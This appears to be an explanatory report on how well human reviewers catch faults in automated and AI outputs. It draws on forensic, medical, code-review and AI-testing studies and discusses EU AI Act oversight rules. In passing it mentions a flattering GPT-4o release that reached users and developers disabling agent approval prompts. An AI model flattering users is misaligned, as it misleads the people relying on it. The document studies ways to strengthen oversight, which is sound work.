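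This argument shows that the error didn't require pressure from colleagues, but the FBI's earlier answer may still have influenced the expert. He knew that answer because the court had asked him to review it. He later said that after he found eight matching features, his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". A reviewer who did not know the FBI's answer might also have made the mistake, because the prints were so similar. The second FBI examiner's reasoning remains unknown, because he declined an interview and the FBI had not required him to write it down.

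The Spanish police knew the FBI's answer, and the first examiner had prepared his chart of 15 features for them, but on 13 April they told the FBI that their comparison was negative. Two days later, the FBI repeated that it was "absolutely confident", without having asked for the reasons behind the Spanish result or given the prints to a new examiner. The FBI withdrew the match more than five weeks after the Spanish report, so a lack of time can't explain why it didn't look again.

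The examiners did not know Mayfield's religion when they made the match, but by mid-April they had learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising. This is a guess made in hindsight, but the examiner had little to gain by volunteering it. The OIG blamed the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence more than Mayfield's background.

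### Did pressure to solve the case matter?

The expert panel blamed the pressure of a high-profile case, but the DOJ OIG found no evidence that it was a significant cause. FBI examiners had worked on many such cases without making this kind of error. They also did not identify most of the other prints from Madrid, although they were under just as much pressure to do so.

Investigations rarely include a comparison like the one between the falsely matched Madrid print and the others. It shows that pressure alone was not enough to produce a false match, but pressure may still have contributed. An examiner eager to find a match may go wrong only when the computer search returns a print that is almost right, and the searches for the other Madrid prints may not have returned one.

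The OIG had a better basis for its conclusions than the panel, which met for two days and accepted many facts from the FBI as given. The OIG had far more documents and could compare the features used to identify Mayfield with those later used to identify Daoud. However, nobody could rerun the case without the time pressure to see whether the result would change.

One panel member told the OIG that he had come across 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on a certification board, all but one involving candidates from a computer search. It makes sense that computer searches would lead to errors, because a large database is likely to contain some very similar prints. But the OIG doesn't give the number of correct identifications, and if nearly all identifications in those years started with a computer search, the figure would be weak evidence that these searches cause more errors.

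The OIG recommended that examiners record the features of an unknown print before they compare it with a suspect's, which would make features added later easy to spot. It also recommended stricter rules for explaining differences between prints, and blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first examiner's result. The OIG was also concerned that the FBI's criteria for calling a comparison inconclusive could put implicit pressure on examiners to declare a match in a difficult case involving a terrible crime.

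### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing new models from months to days and that testing had become less thorough (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called the change "reckless".

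Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) covers the same story. All three articles repeat the Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks, but that policy doesn't show how many days testers actually had.

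The report is good evidence that some testers had little time, though people unhappy with a change may be more willing to talk to journalists. It doesn't show that the shorter tests led OpenAI to release a model with a dangerous fault. Showing that would require finding such a fault and establishing that a longer test would probably have caught it.

The effect of shortening a test also depends on how testers find faults. Suppose a model has one dangerous fault, and a six-month test has a 90% chance of finding it. If the testers have the same chance of finding it each day until they do, a one-week test has only about a 9% chance. With ten times as many testers whose work never overlaps, the chance rises to about 59%. Automated tests might raise it further, but any one-week test would miss a fault that takes weeks of experimenting to discover.

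The opposite happened when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in the same month. A fault reached users, but in the company's account the main problem was that it trusted good test results over its testers' doubts, not that it lacked time. Another month of the same tests might have led to the same decision.

A delayed or cancelled release is also ambiguous evidence. If a company holds back a model because of a safety test, the test found something and managers acted on it. That is weak evidence of whether testers had enough time, because the faults they missed are still unknown. A company that delays many releases may have more dangerous models, better tests or more cautious managers than one that delays none.

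AI companies could measure the effect of shorter tests directly. After releasing a model on a shortened schedule, a company could have a separate team keep testing the same version for several months without knowing what the first team had found. The company could then count the serious faults that only the longer test found to see how much it had missed by stopping early. It would also need to record each team's size and tools, since a larger team or newer tools could find more faults in the same amount of time.

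## Does it help to judge first and see the other opinion afterwards?

In judge-first review, the reviewer records a judgement before seeing anyone else's or the machine's. For example, the OIG advised fingerprint examiners to write down a print's features before looking at a suspect's print. In experiments, people who judge first do better than people who have already seen wrong advice, but they tend to lose that advantage if they can change their answer after seeing the advice.

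### What a recorded judgement adds

Suppose an automatic fact-checker labels 100 replies as sound or faulty and gets 80 right. A reviewer who can't see the labels also gets 80 right, and the two make their mistakes independently. They will disagree on 32 replies (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32) and both be wrong on 4. If a third person settles the disagreements correctly, only those 4 mistakes remain.

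Suppose the reviewer sees the fact-checker's label first. On 16 of the replies, the fact-checker is wrong and the reviewer would have been right without seeing the label. If the reviewer accepts the label on half of these, 8 more mistakes look like agreement, and the number of mistakes that nobody re-examines rises from 4 to 12.

A misleading source or a hard question can lead the reviewer and the machine to make the same error, and recording the reviewer's judgement first can't reveal it.

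Judge-first review is also harder to arrange when the AI system's answer is under review, because a reviewer can't judge a reply without reading it. But the reviewer could look up the maximum dose of the painkiller before opening the reply, and a developer could write "only the branches on my machine" before an agent proposes a command. Most experiments test the simpler case where a person and an AI system answer the same question.

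### Judging guilt with a faulty adviser

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases each. The seven witness statements in each case either all pointed towards guilt or all pointed towards innocence. A supposed AI system rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. The rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

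One group gave their own judgement (high, medium or low) and then saw the AI rating, which they could confirm or change. The other group confirmed or changed the AI rating first and then gave their own judgement.

| Share of participants who were right | Judged first | Saw the AI rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, case with a wrong AI rating | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgements, both cases with a right AI rating | 35.1% | 63.2% |
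| After confirming or changing the wrong AI rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who judged first were initially almost twice as likely to read the third case correctly. But after they saw the wrong rating, the number who were right fell from 49 of 74 to 32, and the remaining difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

Only 10 of the 74 people ended up agreeing with the wrong rating, while 32 settled on "medium". In safety review, the effect of that compromise depends on the rules. If any doubt holds an item back, 64 of the 74 would have stopped it, but so would 61 of the 76 who saw the AI rating first. If an item goes out unless the reviewer clearly objects, fewer than half of either group would have stopped it.

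A reviewer's first judgement is more useful if they can't quietly replace it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that an auditor or committee should settle disagreements between the person and the machine. In their first experiment, sending every disagreement to a third person would have caught the wrong rating for at least 66% of participants. If participants' chances of being right in the two sound cases were independent, they were right about 59% of the time in each, so the rule would also have sent on about 41% of the sound ratings.

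A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers, used nine cases and clearer witness statements. The AI system was wrong in three of the cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence but the AI system suggested guilt, people who judged first rated the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had seen the AI rating. When the witnesses pointed to guilt but the AI system suggested innocence, the averages were 80 for those who judged first and 71 for the others. Unlike in the first experiment, judging first did not make people significantly less accurate when the AI system was right.

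The advantage disappeared again at the final step. After confirming or changing the AI ratings, 31% of the judge-first group and 30% of the other group were right in all three cases where the AI rating was wrong. If the cases were independent, 31% would correspond to about 68% accuracy per case. The participants were members of the public and nobody's freedom depended on their answers, so the size of the effect may differ among officials who do this work.

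The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study and the participants in the face-matching experiment also judged first, but both groups still moved towards wrong advice.

### Experts who keep their first answer

Specialists may have the opposite problem. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI system's findings alongside the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings, and could then revise it.

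Those eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, equal to about 5% of the judgements on which they disagreed with the AI system. They were also less likely than the other group to say they would ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. Recording their judgements first made the disagreements visible, but the radiologists mostly treated those judgements as settled.

This may be a form of confirmation bias, in which reviewers defend their own first answer. It didn't clearly harm accuracy. On findings where radiologists usually agree, and the correct answer is most certain, the judge-first group was right 66% of the time when the AI system was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group. When the AI system was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance.

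*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) similarly concludes from earlier research that judging first reduces reliance on wrong advice but also leads experts to use good advice less. For a safety reviewer, the second effect may be acceptable when the advice is an all-clear, since ignoring a correct one causes a delay. Ignoring a correct warning is worse. A procedure could let a reviewer change a judgment from "sound" to "faulty" after seeing the machine's result, but require a second person's agreement to change it from "faulty" to "sound".

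### Making people commit or wait

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", interfaces that interrupt quick acceptance of advice. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

In one design, people made a choice before they saw the advice and could then change their choice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, with a message showing that the AI was processing the image. In a third, the advice appeared only if they clicked a button. The comparison designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately.

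| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Commit, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

The interruptions cut acceptance of wrong advice by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those without any AI. The interruptions also didn't improve overall accuracy. By a rough calculation from the averages, people identified the right ingredient about 72% of the time when correct advice appeared immediately, and 67% of the time when they had to commit to an answer first, wait for the advice or click to see it. People caught more wrong advice but lost some of the benefit of good advice, which is a reasonable trade-off in a job where misses are much worse than delays.

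The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports interrupting people in general but doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than a pause.

Participants rated the interrupting designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. Across all the designs, people handled wrong advice worst when using the ones they liked and trusted most. A company that chooses the review tool its reviewers prefer could therefore get the one that lets the most errors through.

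People who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait called need for cognition, benefited most clearly. Their acceptance of wrong advice fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Those who benefited most also gave the interruptions the lowest ratings for trust and for willingness to use the system often.

### Revealing context in order

Blind second review (the OIG's "blind verification") gives reviewers no chance to defer to the other opinion, because someone else compares the two results. Crime laboratories face a harder problem, because examiners need some information that could also mislead them. For example, a fingerprint examiner eventually has to see the suspect's print.

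Linear sequential unmasking controls the order in which examiners see such information. They examine the evidence from the crime scene before they see the suspect's sample. *Biased and Biasing* links the FBI laboratory's greater use of this approach partly to the OIG's findings about the Mayfield error. An expanded version ranks each further piece of information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert, who should study the questioned document before seeing any of the suspect's writing.

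The argument for judging first rests largely on evidence that context sways examiners. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found effects of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Examiners change some judgements even without new context, so this information may have caused only some of the changes.

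These studies measure how far context can move a judgement, but not how many errors examiners avoid by judging before they see that context. Measuring that would take a trial in which some examiners judge first, others don't, and the researchers know the right answers.

Some forensic scientists object to judging first because they think context makes decisions more accurate. In response, *Science, evidence, law, and justice* presents a mathematical model by Bill Thompson, in which irrelevant information that lowers an examiner's threshold for declaring a match can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person. The model assumes that context has this effect and doesn't measure how often it does. In AI review, context that pushes reviewers towards approval is more worrying. A reviewer could read the reply and record a judgement, then see the fact-checker's result, and see colleagues'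 opinions last.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning is easier to introduce than any change to the order of work. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which participants played clinicians and classified images of tissue as diseased or healthy. They used a simple rule, for example that a sample with more dark cells than light ones was diseased. A simulated AI system advised them on 60 samples and was consistently wrong about one type, which made up 10 of the 60. Participants then classified 25 more samples without it.

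The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI system got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment | What people read beforehand | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
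| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning, never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made significantly fewer errors than people who read nothing about accuracy, though only in the second half of the assisted phase. People who read that 80% were correct did not make significantly fewer errors than those who read nothing. Vicente and Matute conclude that developers should emphasise the error rate. However, the difference between the two wordings was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that one works better than the other.

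The general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased clearly reduced errors in the second experiment, but made almost no difference in the third while people had the AI advice. Across the two experiments combined, error rates were about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. In the third experiment, both the warned and unwarned groups did far worse than people who had never used the AI system.

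It is also unclear whether the warning helped people after the AI system was switched off. In the third experiment, only the unwarned group then did significantly worse than people who had worked alone throughout, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

A general warning may do little because it doesn't tell people which recommendations to doubt. In the third experiment, participants who had noticed errors estimated the AI system's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, whether or not they had read the warning. They still followed the system on the samples where it was wrong. Warnings can also make people too distrustful. Vicente and Matute cite research in which people trusted a fair model less after being warned that it might be biased.

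### The cost per item

Judging first seems to add little time to long reviews. The two groups of veterinary radiologists took a median of 139 and 152 seconds per X-ray, and an average of 189 and 191 seconds. But individual radiologists' averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so a difference of 20 or 30 seconds could have gone unnoticed. The waiting design that Buçinca and colleagues tested has a built-in delay of 30 seconds.

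Judging first could therefore plausibly add up to 30 seconds to a two-minute review, or a quarter more time. With the full 30 seconds added, a reviewer who could check 240 replies in an eight-hour day would check 192. If the extra 30 seconds lowered acceptance of faulty items from 64% to 48%, as in the meal experiment, the time needed to catch each extra fault would depend heavily on how common faults are.

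| Share of items that are faulty | Extra faults caught per 1,000 items | Extra time per 1,000 items | Extra time per additional catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (as in the experiment) | 40 | 8.3 hours | 12.5 minutes |
| 1% | 1.6 | 8.3 hours | 5.2 hours |

Five hours is worth spending if the fault would have deleted a company's data, but not if it is a clumsy sentence. A 30-second wait on each of an agent's permission prompts would add about 50 minutes a day for a developer who answers 100 of them. Many developers would probably switch the prompts off. If an automatic check approved the routine 90%, the wait on the remaining ten would take five minutes.

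Judging first helps hurried reviewers most, although they have the least time to do it. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave participants logic puzzles about medicines for sick aliens. In their second experiment, with 316 people, participants under time pressure answered faster and accepted more wrong advice when the advice came first than when it came after their own answer or not at all. Participants without time pressure did not show this pattern. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, participants who had worked under a timer behaved much the same after the researchers removed it, so reviewers may keep the habits they form in a busy week after the deadline has passed.

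Spending longer on a first answer doesn't guarantee a better judgement. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their initial decision, but their overall accuracy fell.

A reviewer under pressure is likely to treat the first judgement as a formality when there is too little time for a proper check. If looking up a dose takes a minute and the queue allows 40 seconds per reply, the reviewer can only guess. For prompts that people answer in five seconds, this would happen from the start. The guesses would look good because few replies are faulty, so "sound" is nearly always the right answer. The form can also make guessing easier. In the X-ray experiment, every answer was preset to "no". A review form preset to "sound" would let a reviewer submit that judgement without considering the reply.

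A company could look for reviewers whose first judgements take only a few seconds and are almost always "sound". It could also ask for something harder to fake than a verdict, such as the maximum dose of the painkiller. Reviewers would have to enter this for every reply, whereas in the emissions experiment only people who objected had extra work.

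## Do second reviewers, checklists and planted errors help?

A second reviewer catches some of the errors that the first one misses, but fewer if the two tend to miss the same ones.

### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so adding the second reviewer raises the detection rate from 80% to 96%. If they have similar blind spots and the second misses 60% of the faults the first missed, both will miss 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, and the detection rate rises only to 88%.

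The extra catches take time. In the earlier example, a reviewer checked 2,000 outputs and approved 1,885, including four unsafe ones. An equally able second reviewer who spends two minutes on each approved output needs about 63 hours. If the two reviewers' misses are independent, the second catches about three of the four unsafe outputs, and each catch takes 20 hours. If the second repeats 60% of the first one's misses, each catch takes 39 hours. In both cases, the second reviewer also blocks about 94 safe outputs.

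Two reviewers can miss the same faults without influencing each other, because some faults are harder to find. Suppose half of all faults are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 35%. Each reviewer misses 20% overall. Working separately, both will miss about 0.25% of the easy faults and 12.25% of the hard ones, or about 6% of all faults. Hiding one reviewer's result from the other can't reduce this to 4%, the figure you'd get by multiplying 20% by 20%.

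*Independent Double Checks*, an article by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, explains why some errors get past two people. If a nurse miscalculates a dose, a colleague who repeats the calculation will rarely make the same mistake. But a badly designed label that misled the nurse may mislead the colleague too. A fluent AI answer that contains a mistake is more like the label, because every reviewer reads the same persuasive text.

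### Two nurses checking one dose

Medicine has the most evidence on second reviewers because many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses with a simulated sepsis patient. They planted two errors, a wrong vial and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight.

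| | Single check | Double check |
|---|---|---|
| Caught the wrong vial | 54% | 100% |
| Caught the wrong dose | 9% | 33% |

A nurse can spot a wrong vial by reading the label, but has to redo the calculation to spot a wrong dose. When two nurses checked, only seven of 21 pairs caught the wrong dose, compared with two of 22 without the second check, a difference that was not statistically significant (NursingCenter, 2019).

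ISMP also cites studies in which a second check caught 95% of errors, and calculates that such a check would cut a 10% error rate to 0.5%. A check that caught only a third of errors, as in the dosing test, would cut it to about 6.7%.

On hospital wards, second checks that are supposed to be independent often aren't. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes a study in which her team watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney give more than 5,100 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of them, but 93% of these got a "primed" check, in which one nurse told the other what to expect. Only 36 doses, or 1%, got an independent check. ISMP gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?"

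Nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses when they did the required double check and 71 when they skipped it or left it incomplete. The count included any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors, so many were minor. After adjustment, the odds of an error with a double check could have been from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit remains possible.

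Where the policy let nurses choose whether to ask for a second check, they made 29 errors per 100 doses when they asked and 37 when they didn't. A nurse who asks may have a particular doubt, which gives the colleague something specific to check. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they weren't handling other tasks at the same time, which could explain part of the difference.

Westbrook's team then tested independent checks directly in a simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Each pair used single checks for some sets of medicines and independent double checks for others.

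| Share of planted errors caught | Single check | Independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66% | 78% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63% | 83% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73% | 67% |

Two nurses who each caught 66% independently would together have caught about 89%. The pairs caught 78%, as if the second nurse had missed two-thirds of what the first missed. The small drop among less experienced nurses could easily be due to chance, but they clearly gained much less than their more experienced colleagues. Independent checks also added about five minutes per set of medicines.

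Westbrook attributes the shortfall to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort on a shared task. Less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair. Knowing that a colleague will check afterwards may make the first check worse. A company that adds a second reviewer should measure the first reviewer's detection rate before and after the change.

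Westbrook leads a coalition that wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks. She cites a children's intensive care unit in the United States that dropped the requirement for high-risk medicines and saw no rise in errors or deaths among 4,417 children over 40 months. This supports her case against double checks as nurses usually perform them, but it is weaker evidence against independent second checks, which helped experienced nurses in her own trial. However, nurses told her team that independent checks weren't feasible on busy wards.

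An earlier systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), found 13 studies and too little evidence to say whether double checks reduce errors. Only three of the studies reported whether they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones, and none measured harm to patients. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out that a documented check may not have been an independent one, so two signatures on a record are weak evidence that the check was independent. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, staff typically carried out only one of the seven steps in a double check.

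An AI company could enforce independence between reviewers more easily than a hospital can. Software can send the same output to two reviewers at different times, hide each one's verdict from the other and pass disagreements to a third person. But both reviewers may still expect the output to be sound, and software can't prevent that.

### Checklists in operating theatres

A checklist tells reviewers what to examine, so that they don't skip steps because they are rushed or check only what they expect to be right. The most famous results come from surgery. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) compared patients at eight hospitals around the world before and after the hospitals introduced a 19-item checklist meant to improve surgical teams' communication and make care more consistent. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications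 fell from 11% to 7%.

The study compared 3,733 patients treated before hospitals adopted the checklist with 3,955 treated afterward. The death rates work out to roughly 56 deaths before and 32 after. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements during the same period could account for some of the fall in deaths.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations done before hospitals across the province adopted checklists with about 106,000 done afterwards, at 101 hospitals.

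| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The odds of death after hospitals introduced the checklist could have been between 20% lower and 3% higher. That range includes a useful benefit but not the near halving that the eight hospitals reported. Ontario's patients were at lower risk, and about 60% had day surgery, which left fewer deaths to prevent. But Urbach and colleagues also found no significant reduction in deaths among emergency patients, whose risk was much higher.

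Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted those figures in an editorial covered by The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014). If staff ticked the boxes without making the checks, the study measured only the effect of requiring a form. Urbach and colleagues note that only studies that combined checklists with team training or a wider safety programme had matched the 2009 results. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals had used some kind of special or educational programme, so simply having one was not enough to reproduce those results.

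Neither study counted how many errors people caught. Even if a checklist helps surgical teams spot more mistakes, the number of deaths may barely change, because most mistakes aren't fatal.

### Checklists in code review

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) measured detection directly by asking 150 developers to review a code change with two security flaws, an error message that revealed sensitive data and an outdated method of protecting passwords. They randomly assigned developers to review the code without special instructions, to look for security problems, or to look for them using one of two checklists. One checklist was general, and the other was shorter and tailored to this change and its flaws.

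| | Found the revealing message | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions (33 people) | 3% | 21% |
| Told to look for security problems (41) | 46% | 61% |
| Same, with a general checklist (35) | 46% | 57% |
| Same, with a tailored checklist (41) | 46% | 68% |

Telling developers what to look for raised the average detection rate from about 12% to 54%, which is about 4.5 times as high. Braz and colleagues report that it made developers eight times as likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

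The checklists added no statistically significant benefit, though the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a gain of 15 percentage points. Judging by developers' comments, one reason may be that a checklist can direct reviewers to the right line without giving them the knowledge to judge it. Some developers went back to the code after reading an item and found the flaw, but others didn't know that the password method was unsafe.

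Checklists helped in some older studies of formal code inspection and made no difference in others, according to Braz and colleagues. A very specific item seems to help when people would otherwise skip a step. ISMP describes a simulation in which nurses with a checklist caught 15% of the cases where a medicine was about to go to the wrong patient, and 80% when the checklist told them to verify the patient's identity.

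For the painkiller reply, "look up the maximum dose for this customer's age" would be a stronger checklist item than "check the medical facts". But a checklist can cover only the faults its writers thought of. Braz and colleagues' results don't show what else developers missed while they concentrated on security. A reviewer who has two minutes to work through ten items about medicines may not notice that the reply answers the wrong question.

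### Planted errors as a remedy

Planting known faults in the queue, as airports do with images of weapons, can also improve detection. Reviewers then encounter faults more often and, if the software responds at once, learn of misses they would otherwise never discover.

How planted errors affect false alarms depends on why reviewers were missing faults. Suppose planted errors make the reviewer who catches 16 of 20 unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 99 sound ones more willing to flag outputs, lowering the criterion from 0.40 to 0.20 without changing sensitivity. Now suppose another reviewer with the same ability had been approving every fourth output unread, and planted errors end that habit.

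| What planted errors change | Unsafe outputs caught (of 20) | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to flag | From 16 to 17 | From 99 to about 147 | Nearly 50 |
| Lapses of attention | From 12 to 16 | From 74 to 99 | About 6 |

Planting errors is therefore a much better bargain for inattentive reviewers than for reluctant ones.

The evidence that planted errors help reviewers find real faults is weaker than their long use at airports might suggest. Becker and colleagues found that students improved mainly at finding targets that resembled the planted ones. All the airport screeners in Buser and colleagues' study worked with planted images, so their scores can't show how many weapons they would have missed without the images.

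To plant errors in a queue of AI outputs, an expert could change one fact in a reply they had already verified, such as replacing a child's dose with an adult's. The software would insert the altered reply among the real ones. Once the reviewer had decided, it would reveal the planted error and remove the reply, so that no customer received it even if the reviewer approved it. Adding 40 such replies to 2,000 real ones would take a reviewer 80 more minutes, at two minutes each, and would triple the number of faulty items from 20 to 60.

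A company would have to change the planted faults regularly and include the kinds that reviewers tend to miss. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, the median participant found six of the eight hazards, but only 55% noticed the wrong drug and only 55% noticed an allergy in the patient's record. If a company planted only obvious faults, its reviewers might learn to look only for those. It would also have to include replies verified as sound in the queue, to tell whether its reviewers were becoming more accurate or merely more suspicious.

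Planted errors might also help people who approve an agent's commands. For a developer who sees a dangerous command every ten working days, adding one harmless imitation a day would make commands that look dangerous about 11 times as common. As in Anthropic's experiment, the software could change only the text of the approval prompt. But developers might find the tests irritating and turn the prompts off, as many already do.

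### Shorter sessions and fewer items

Limits on workload are often recommended, but the evidence for them is modest. Embedded Artistry's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, a blog post, repeats advice from SmartBear, which sells a code review tool. SmartBear advises reviewers to read no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at less than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and claims that reviews of that size find 70% to 90% of defects. At those speeds, the typical 61-line pull request at the company He and colleagues studied would take seven to 12 minutes, and a reviewer would reach the 400-line limit after six or seven of them.

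*Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) cites research that links decision fatigue and frequent switches of attention to slower and less effective code reviews. By contrast, ISMP describes a pharmacy experiment in which second checks caught 95% of planted errors, and neither workload nor time since the shift began affected that share. The checkers' routine may have protected them, or the errors may have been easy to see.

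Breaks can at best restore the performance of a fresh reviewer, and Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

Sending reviewers fewer outputs gives them more time for each one. Suppose a reviewer has 20 hours for 2,000 outputs, or 36 seconds each, and 20 of the outputs are unsafe. An automatic filter that sent the reviewer only 200 outputs, including 18 of the unsafe ones, would leave six minutes for each. A reviewer who caught 80% of the unsafe outputs at that pace would catch about 14. To do as well without the filter, the reviewer would have to catch 72% of the unsafe outputs at 36 seconds each.

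Reviewers never see the two unsafe outputs that the filter lets through, so they can't report them to the company. The company could plant errors before the filter as well as after it, and send reviewers a random sample of what the filter passed.

ISMP advises hospitals to reserve double checks for the tasks and medicines that could do most harm, because a few well-placed checks work better than many hurried ones. It also recommends using machines for the checks that suit them. Barcode scanning is more reliable than a second nurse at confirming that a medicine matches the patient and the prescription, while a second nurse may be the best check on an infusion pump's settings.

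### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies on several of these ideas. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias.

Awareness alone seems to be a weak protection, since general warnings had mixed results in Vicente and Matute's experiments. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for oversight proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it sets no minimum detection rate or maximum workload for overseers.

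The article is stricter about remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database). Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" suggests independent checks, but the article doesn't explicitly require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer. Both people also know that the system has proposed a match, which creates the same kind of expectation that the examiners in the Mayfield case faced. The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, and in these fields someone can lose their freedom because of a false match.

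None of this applies yet, because amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as biometric identification from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, take effect on 2 August 2028. Before the rules apply, organisations that plan to use remote identification could plant false matches to find out how often both of their verifiers accept one.

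## When should a reviewer be unable to override a block?

Second reviewers, checklists and planted errors help people notice faults, but someone can still approve a dangerous item. A block takes away some of that freedom, even from people who have a good reason to go ahead. Its value therefore depends on how often it is wrong, how much harm it prevents and how people react to it.

### From a warning to a hard stop

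| Type | What the person must do to go ahead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Close it | A pop-up about two drugs that interact |
| Warning that demands a reason | Type or select an explanation | Most hospital alerts about drug allergies |
| Block that a second person can lift | Get someone else's approval | A prescription that needs another doctor's signature |
| Full hard stop | Nothing works, so the person must do something else | A circuit that keeps a radiation beam off |

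Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, count the last two types as hard stops because the person facing the block can't override it alone. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses the term more loosely, for any alert that a prescriber must respond to before moving on, even a single tick-box. A company that says it uses hard stops should therefore also say who can lift them.

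Requiring a reason for an override doesn't seem to stop many people. *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* (Abu Esba, Al Moaiseib et al., 2024) cites a review of allergy alerts in hospitals. In 13 of the 14 systems, staff could override an alert if they gave a reason, and they overrode 97% of alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites an older finding that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

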